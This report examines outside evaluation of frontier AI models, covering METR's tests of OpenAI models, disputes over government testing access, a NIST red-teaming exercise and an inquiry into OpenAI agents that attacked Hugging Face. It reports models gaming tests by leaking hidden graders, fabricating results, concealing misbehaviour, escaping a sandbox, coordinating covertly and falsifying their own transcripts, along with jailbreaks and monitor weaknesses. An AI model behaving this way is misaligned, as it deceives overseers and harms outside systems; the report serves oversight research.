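*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published by the Washington research institution Brookings, states the contrary view in its title. Leading companies have now promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and the article is about how to make sure the results are useful.

A tester with full access to a model's activations still has to interpret them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analysed a large model. Cotra describes a similar problem with ordinary tests of alignment. When a model scores well, it is hard to tell whether it behaves well in general or has learned in training to game the tests. More access would help researchers investigate that question, but it would not give them an agreed way to answer it.

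Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with only a few days can make little use of extra documents. Adan and colleagues argue that access has to come with control over what to test, how to test it, what to publish and whether the work can continue. In the evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed the tests but depended on others for computers, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

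These problems don't justify shallower access, since a tester who sees only answers has them too and has less to work with. But they do make the level of access a poor measure of a test's value. A laboratory with Corvid's weights and one week might learn less about fraudulent payments than one with three months, output probabilities and a free choice of prompts.

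## Time and access before release: METR's tests of OpenAI models

METR has tested OpenAI's models with the company's help since GPT-4 in 2023. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports that cover them. The last four, published between April 2025 and June 2026, show how METR's time and access changed while the models improved quickly. METR had far more to work with by the end than at the start, but its last test gave the least certain result.

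METR's main measure is the time horizon. It sets a model software tasks, most of which skilled people have also completed against the clock, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long each task takes a person:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model may finish much sooner than a person would.

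### o3 and o4-mini, April 2025

METR published its results for o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released both models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR tested them "in a relatively short time" and with only "simple agent scaffolds". It expected the models to score higher with more elicitation, so its figures were closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what they could do.

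The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for safety checks. OpenAI denied that safety had suffered. Both could be right, since a company can test a model thoroughly itself and still leave outsiders too little time to check its work. METR's remark about its own test doesn't show that METR was one of those testers.

METR also found that o3 often raised its test scores by means other than doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), models that cheated this way knew that the user would not want it and did it anyway.

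METR said then that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage its risks. It had argued this at more length in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, so a test timed for the launch can come too late.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR and other outside evaluators much more access than usual. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said this access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR could now examine the model's reasoning, and it used another AI system to search it for signs of trouble. METR found many cases of cheating, and the search also helped persuade it that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on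 purpose. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR needed some facts that it could not establish with its own tests. For example, if OpenAI had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, METR could learn very little from their absence. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about such facts, and says the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

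Readers saw only part of this exchange. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the public report's omissions, including details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI's exact words justified METR's reliance on them.

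METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. It included the same notice in both of its later reports on OpenAI models.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The next report, on a coding model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes a diary of the test in November 2025. METR records these steps:

- 4 November: METR gets access to an early version of the model.
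- 5 November: OpenAI adds access to the model's reasoning, and METR sends its checklist.
- 7 November: METR gets a second version.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most important questions on the checklist.
- 11 November: OpenAI says that the second version is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that version's results, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
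- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

METR collected most of its published results after the warning, so it had two days of reliable testing before it owed OpenAI a draft, and a week before publication on 19 November. Because the launch was close, the delay reduced METR's testing time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld news of the bug, and bugs do turn up late in software development. Even without the bug, METR's ten days would have been well short of the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues proposed as a minimum for their lowest level of access.

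OpenAI offered access to the model's reasoning without "zero data retention", a setting under which a developer keeps no record of what a tester sends or receives, so a tester with secret tasks has good reason to use that access sparingly. METR examined the reasoning from 81 runs, including some on an early version of the model. Its monitor, built on GPT-5, flagged seven runs for possible underperformance, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples, so it might miss about one real case in five, or more if a model's intentions were better hidden than in those examples.

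METR estimated the time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating. Staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them, and METR counted those as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes but would not have changed the conclusion.

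METR also tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, in case METR's usual scaffold was limiting its performance. The model appeared to do much worse in Codex, with an estimated time horizon below an hour, although technical constraints prevented METR from using exactly the same tasks. In April, METR had listed simple scaffolds as one of its weaknesses, but by November its own scaffold seemed to suit its tasks better than OpenAI's did.

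The report also summarises OpenAI's answers to the checklist. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR said it had not verified these answers and had assumed they were true.

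Written answers are useful because they commit the company to claims that a later inquiry could contradict, but readers cannot evaluate all of them. METR projected that, in the worst case, the time horizon of OpenAI's models might reach about 13 hours within six months, by April 2026. It argued that the risk of an AI takeover would stay very low as long as the horizon stayed below 20 hours. It based that limit partly on confidential information from OpenAI, which it could mention but not publish.

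### OpenAI's reasons and its right to approve

On the day METR published that report, OpenAI said it uses outside testers because they bring different methods, guard against blind spots and reduce the risk that a company confirms what it already believes. Publishing their work is also meant to build public trust. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are ready for the public, and provides more sensitive access when testers need it to answer a particular safety question.

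Some outside assessors are subject experts with no tests of their own. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of these experts a helpful-only model and asked them to design biological scenarios and work through them. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its release decisions, but the only change it describes was to its retraining experiment on gpt-oss.

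OpenAI and METR describe the approval of texts slightly differently. OpenAI includes factual accuracy among the things it checks. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential information and intellectual property, but not approval of its conclusions about risk. Checking accuracy gives a company more room to object, because it can often dispute a fact behind a conclusion it dislikes. METR says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the reviews.

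METR thinks it very reasonable for a developer to check that a tester has not accidentally revealed trade secrets, and says that less formal arrangements let both sides try out methods without the friction of formal oversight. But it also points out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat its evaluations as "robust formal oversight". METR could freely publish findings that relied only on information that had since become public, such as a time horizon for a publicly released model. The right to block therefore mattered most for findings based on the deeper access that OpenAI had begun to provide.

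### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one test

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June 2026, and METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation the same day. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. It had also given METR a guide to setting up Codex, updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, and information about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR did not give dates for the test in its summary.

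Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR acknowledged that its own prompts and the wording of its tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

METR then had three ways to score the runs. If it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it excluded the runs with cheating, the horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

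A hypothetical example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Tern tests Corvid's model on tasks that take a person 1, 4, 16 or 64 hours, with the same number of attempts at each length. The model solves 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of them without cheating. It also passes by cheating in 30 percent of attempts at the 16-hour tasks and 40 percent at the 64-hour tasks.

| How Tern treats cheating | Success at 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours | Fitted time horizon |
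|---|---|---|
| As failure | 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 8 hours |
| Leaves those runs out | 80%, 60%, 57%, 33% | about 17 hours |
| As success | 80%, 60%, 70%, 60% | about 700 hours |

In the last row, the model never drops below 60 percent, so the curve crosses 50 percent only at lengths for which Tern has no tasks, and the 700 hours is a guess. The first row counts every run with cheating as a failure, which can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Leaving these runs out avoids both errors but discards evidence about the longest tasks, which matter most. METR lost all its data on several of them this way.

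The choice of rule changed the estimate by about 40 percent for Codex-Max and at least 24-fold for Sol. The wide range of estimates for Sol also left METR's earlier projection hard to check. Sol arrived a little after the six months ended, and its three figures fall on both sides of the 20-hour limit.

More access would not have fixed this. METR could read Sol's reasoning and see it cheat, but could not tell from that how well Sol would have done if it had worked honestly. METR would have needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or a model less inclined to cheat. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

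METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the higher of two danger levels for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Because its own measurement was unusable, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol does not reach even the lower level, "High". METR's judgement is compatible with that rating but doesn't establish it. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Sol cheated on tasks and made up research results, as R&D World noted.

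### The same tester at Anthropic

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was similar in scale. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, used five tasks, and asked whether the model was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It did not assess alignment or try to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary without payment, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks earlier, had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that external testing was consistent with the company's own finding that the model remained far from replacing its researchers.

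| Model | Time | What METR had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively short" | Simple scaffolds | Scores that METR expected to rise with more effort; frequent cheating by o3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Interim report due six days before release | Reasoning text, checklist answers | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 10 days from first access to draft | Reasoning text from 81 runs, checklist answers | 2 hours 42 minutes |
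| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No dates published | Raw chain of thought, version without safeguards, incident information, questionnaire answers | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days | Model access for five tasks | Consistent with Anthropic's own finding, according to Anthropic |

### What METR had to take on trust

OpenAI set the timetable throughout. METR's four reports on OpenAI's models came out on the day of release, so the public learned METR's conclusions only after OpenAI had decided to go ahead. OpenAI had the interim report on GPT-5 and the draft on Codex-Max before then. It could have delayed a launch in response to a warning in either document, but the public would not have known about the warning at that point.

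METR also depended on OpenAI for its view of how Sol behaved inside the company. OpenAI disclosed incidents such as the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behaviour and that the company had reported it. It thought that worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have shown up too. METR also said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

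The first half of this argument is weaker, because catching clumsy misconduct does not show that a monitor would catch careful misconduct, and METR could count only the incidents that OpenAI had both noticed and shared. METR's worry about future models is better founded, but it implies that a tester could not settle whether a model is safe from either a clean record or a bad one. METR concluded that ordinary testing before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

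METR got some of that access within months. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In June, METR had cited that kind of monitoring as one reason for reassurance, though it had only OpenAI's account of how well it worked. The vulnerabilities do not prove that any model had evaded the monitor.

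## Government testing: models kept from the UK institute and an unpublished US report

METR could test OpenAI's models only as far as OpenAI allowed. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also test models by invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model.

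### What developers promised

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Britain launched the institute the same month.

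At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' risks before release and to consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by outside experts, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the home government is the US government. A company that let the US government test a model but not the UK government could argue that it had kept its Seoul promise, though it would be harder to argue that it had kept the Bletchley one.

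In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute, since renamed CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements set terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, do joint research on their risks and suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentioned no power to delay a release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results afterwards.

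Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Governments closely guard information about several of these subjects, even from allies.

Arguments over access began within months of Bletchley. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know what the UK institute's tests involved, how long they would take and what would happen if one found a problem. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. A year later, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing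 Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments and had given the model to the institute, but it told Time that it had done so only after the release.

### A test with no power over release

The institute did test GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from general release, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users it had not vetted.

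The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that defeated those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not test the final version properly, so it could not say whether the fix worked.

A useful retest need not have taken long. Suppose the fix closed one hole but left others that were just as easy to find, so that experts would still break through once every six hours on average. Then:

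chance of finding no jailbreak in t hours = e^(−t/6)

After 24 hours of expert work, the chance is about 2 percent. Three working days without a jailbreak would have been good evidence that OpenAI had fixed more than a single vulnerability. The average is an assumption, since the institute may have found its first jailbreak unusually quickly or slowly, but even a short retest would have given the public information besides OpenAI's own account.

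The fix may well have worked, and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But the institute could not delay the launch until it had checked the fix, and OpenAI was not required to wait. Transformer concluded that no developer should make such a decision alone.

### Washington begins to decide who gets models

The US government started intervening in model releases that summer, mostly without publishing test results. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and national security. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes the administration's approach as voluntary.

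Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. CAISI would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies, but some officials thought the order had given its job to a new group.

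On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", including the company's foreign employees. The government was worried about a jailbreak, whose seriousness was in dispute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Anthropic later restored access.

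Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners the next day. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) argued that power over access had shifted from the companies to the government.

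By August the White House had a testing framework. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme under which developers could let federal agencies test whether a model can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyber-attacks. The review is classified, and outsiders struggled to learn the details of its rules. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and jointly asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

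### The September 2026 dispute

The UK institute had earlier been the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of the first Mythos, which Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*. Within a week, the institute warned publicly that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to approved partners only. It did not submit the model to the UK institute. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations and had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

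Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that the government had a say, but does not show whether officials told Anthropic to keep the model from the institute or the company chose to do so itself.

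The British government's public response was mild. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Cabinet Office statement that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The press reported greater private anxiety, including fears of American protectionism. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a worry in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

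On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to cover that week's launches.

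A senior US official defended the request to Politico by saying that the companies were American and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

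| Model | Launch in 2026 | The UK institute's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | April, restricted | Tested it and soon published the results |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Tested it but could not verify the final safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | Did not receive it for testing before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly had to wait for the US review |

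The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra, a model whose cybersecurity capability OpenAI rated "critical". American agencies may have finished testing Astra first, which would fit the policy, but neither government has said so.

The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in American systems is safer to share once those flaws are fixed. The institute's own tests had also recently gone wrong. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during 122 test runs in late July. The institute found no real-world harm, and the US official did not cite these incidents as a reason.

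But the argument is much weaker for models already on sale. By the time Politico reported the request, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna had launched, so the institute could no longer warn anyone before release. METR's test of Opus 5.5 was narrower and could not replace one by the UK institute, but it shows that Anthropic was able to share the model with some outsiders before launch.

### What changed in October

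On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, American partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. The institute got access to later models, and its study of how well people can monitor AI agents included a version of Mythos 5.2.

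The British government responded by preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listing the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules.

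Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. Among other things, they suggest that it help firms run tests with Inspect, its free evaluation software, which other national institutes already use. Others could then use British methods to test models that British officials cannot access. But the institute would have to trust their reports of the results, and its own tests are meant to spare the public from relying on such reports.

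By December both sides described the relationship as healthy. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December from the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore, says that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to MPs the next day that the company looks forward to continuing its work with the institute (White, 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Neither document promises that the institute will receive every new model or says what would happen if Washington repeated its request.

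### The NIST exercise of October 2024

In an earlier American case, the testers had all the access they needed, but the government did not publish their findings. Will Knight reported this in Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025).

NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in testing AI systems, as part of a programme for assessing AI's risks and effects. Applicants first competed in an online qualifying round. In October 2024 several dozen researchers then met at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, and spent two days attacking four systems:

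- Llama, Meta's language model
- Anote, a platform for building and fine-tuning AI models
- a product from Robust Intelligence, by then part of Cisco, that blocks attacks on AI systems
- Synthesia's platform for generating video avatars

The systems' developers also sent people to the exercise. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who took part, told Wired that being able to talk to these people during the tests made the exercise especially rewarding. Most testers described so far had to write to the developer and wait for a reply.

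The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation, leaking personal data and helping with cyber-attacks. One participant said that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu worked particularly well for getting Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups. The researchers were trying to make the systems fail, so the total does not measure how often they failed in ordinary use.

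The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance, AI 600-1, which lists the risks of generative AI, from false information to users' emotional attachment to chatbots. When participants used it to classify what they found, they judged some categories useful and others too vaguely defined to apply. This was arguably the most valuable result, because companies across the country were using the guidance to plan their own tests. Qian Zhang said that publishing the report would have helped others learn how the framework could and could not be applied to red-teaming.

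NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration but never published it. People familiar with the matter told Wired it was one of several AI documents the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing any paper had become very difficult even under President Biden, and that it felt like research on climate change or cigarettes. One participant suspected a move away from subjects linked to diversity. Others thought officials had become more interested in AI's role in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or wanted a closer relationship with big technology companies. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, did not reply to Wired.

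Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some were guessing at motives, but they agreed that politics played a part, and none said that NIST had doubted the findings. The report stalled while Biden's officials were still in charge, which makes it harder to blame only one administration. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its main risk framework. The plan also called for a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws in AI systems, much like the one whose results NIST had shelved.

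### No model, or no readers

The UK institute's lack of access in September 2026 was easier to notice than NIST's unpublished report. People expected the institute to test each important model, so the Financial Times could report its absence from testing of Mythos 5.1 about a week after the model launched. The White House changed course within weeks of Politico's report. Few outsiders were waiting for a NIST report, and Wired's account appeared some nine months after the exercise, when developers had already replaced many 2024 models.

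A missing test, however, loses more information than an unpublished report. Nobody can reconstruct what British testers would have found in Mythos 5.1 before its launch. NIST could still publish its report, and the companies whose staff attended had a chance to fix the problems they saw. The report's criticism of the risk categories would also have stayed useful after the models were replaced. Withholding it most hurt those who did not attend, such as a small company planning its own red-teaming exercise with the same vague definitions.

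CAISI's position after June 2026 is more like NIST's than the UK institute's. Its staff can still test models, but officials decide whether anyone outside government learns the results.

### The case for testing in secret

Governments hold threat information that private testers don't, which is a good reason to keep some of their tests confidential. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had been working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to assess what information about nuclear weapons its models could provide. An expert who knows which steps are hardest for a bomb maker can tell whether a model's answer would help, but publishing the test questions would reveal those steps.

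Test results can be dangerous too, for example if they list unpatched flaws that a model found in a power grid. A developer may also show a government more, such as the weaknesses of its filters, if it trusts officials to keep the details private.

These reasons justify withholding particular details, but a tester can often do that and still publish the rest of the result. The UK institute told the public that its experts had beaten GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and readers could understand the warning without the prompts. NIST could similarly have removed the working attacks on Llama and published the number of flaws, the kinds of harm and the complaints about its risk categories.

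Secret testing is also easier to defend when the government can act on what it finds. A regulator that could delay an unsafe launch might protect the public without publishing anything, though the public would have to trust its judgement. The request to limit GPT-5.6 came closest to this kind of intervention. Axios' source said officials cited security concerns, but outsiders could not tell whether a test had prompted the request or what OpenAI would have to change before a wider release.

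## Investigating an incident after the fact: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had only OpenAI's account of how the model behaved inside the company. Within weeks, copies of Sol took part in an attack on another company, and METR was able to read the reasoning they wrote during the attack.

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. Hundreds of agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise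 its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a much narrower investigation, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the results. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, this time worth about $400,000.

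The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question.

OpenAI first gave the investigators two days, ending on 31 July. It supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up. The investigators asked for more and received roughly 200 further transcripts. They also received the full set of 1.2 million board entries, though only late on the final day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions.

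OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. This time they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25 percent. The transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, therefore covered only a minority of the activity.

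OpenAI then extended the access again, to 15 and 16 August, and supplied about 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and probably identified the agents behind six more. With one message in the sample unaccounted for, agents missing from the records could have written up to about 5 percent of all the board's messages. METR's estimate that it had records of the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity is therefore slightly stronger than this sample supports.

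The extra time changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. OpenAI also made the work practical by raising METR's limit on model use tenfold and turning off cybersecurity filters that had interfered with the analysis.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Before this was known, people believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

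Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated grader they expected to face. OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. The agents did not submit them because they thought the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

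Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. In October it argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security infrastructure.

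### What the investigators lacked

Critics of the investigation said that METR lacked access to the main model, could not run experiments to isolate causes, and relied on a participant in the attack to read the evidence. METR's full report confirms all three points, with some qualifications.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that METR could not query. The rest ran on Sol, which METR could use. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the research model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the incident. Those steps were a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but they don't explain why OpenAI could not have reopened it for a supervised test.

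The "experiments" that Wijk and colleagues describe were analyses of existing records, such as searching every transcript for signs of deception. To isolate a cause, they would have had to rerun the agents, changing one condition at a time. For example, Corvid, the invented developer, could give 200 agents solvable tasks and 200 otherwise identical agents impossible ones. If 2 agents in the first group and 60 in the second tried to break out, the impossible tasks would very probably be the cause.

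METR had to answer the question about the benchmark without such a comparison. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The benchmark probably contributed, but it is impossible to tell from the records how much. The records also don't rule out another explanation, from an OpenAI researcher who noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training might explain why so many agents took orders from others, but the agreement didn't allow for investigating it.

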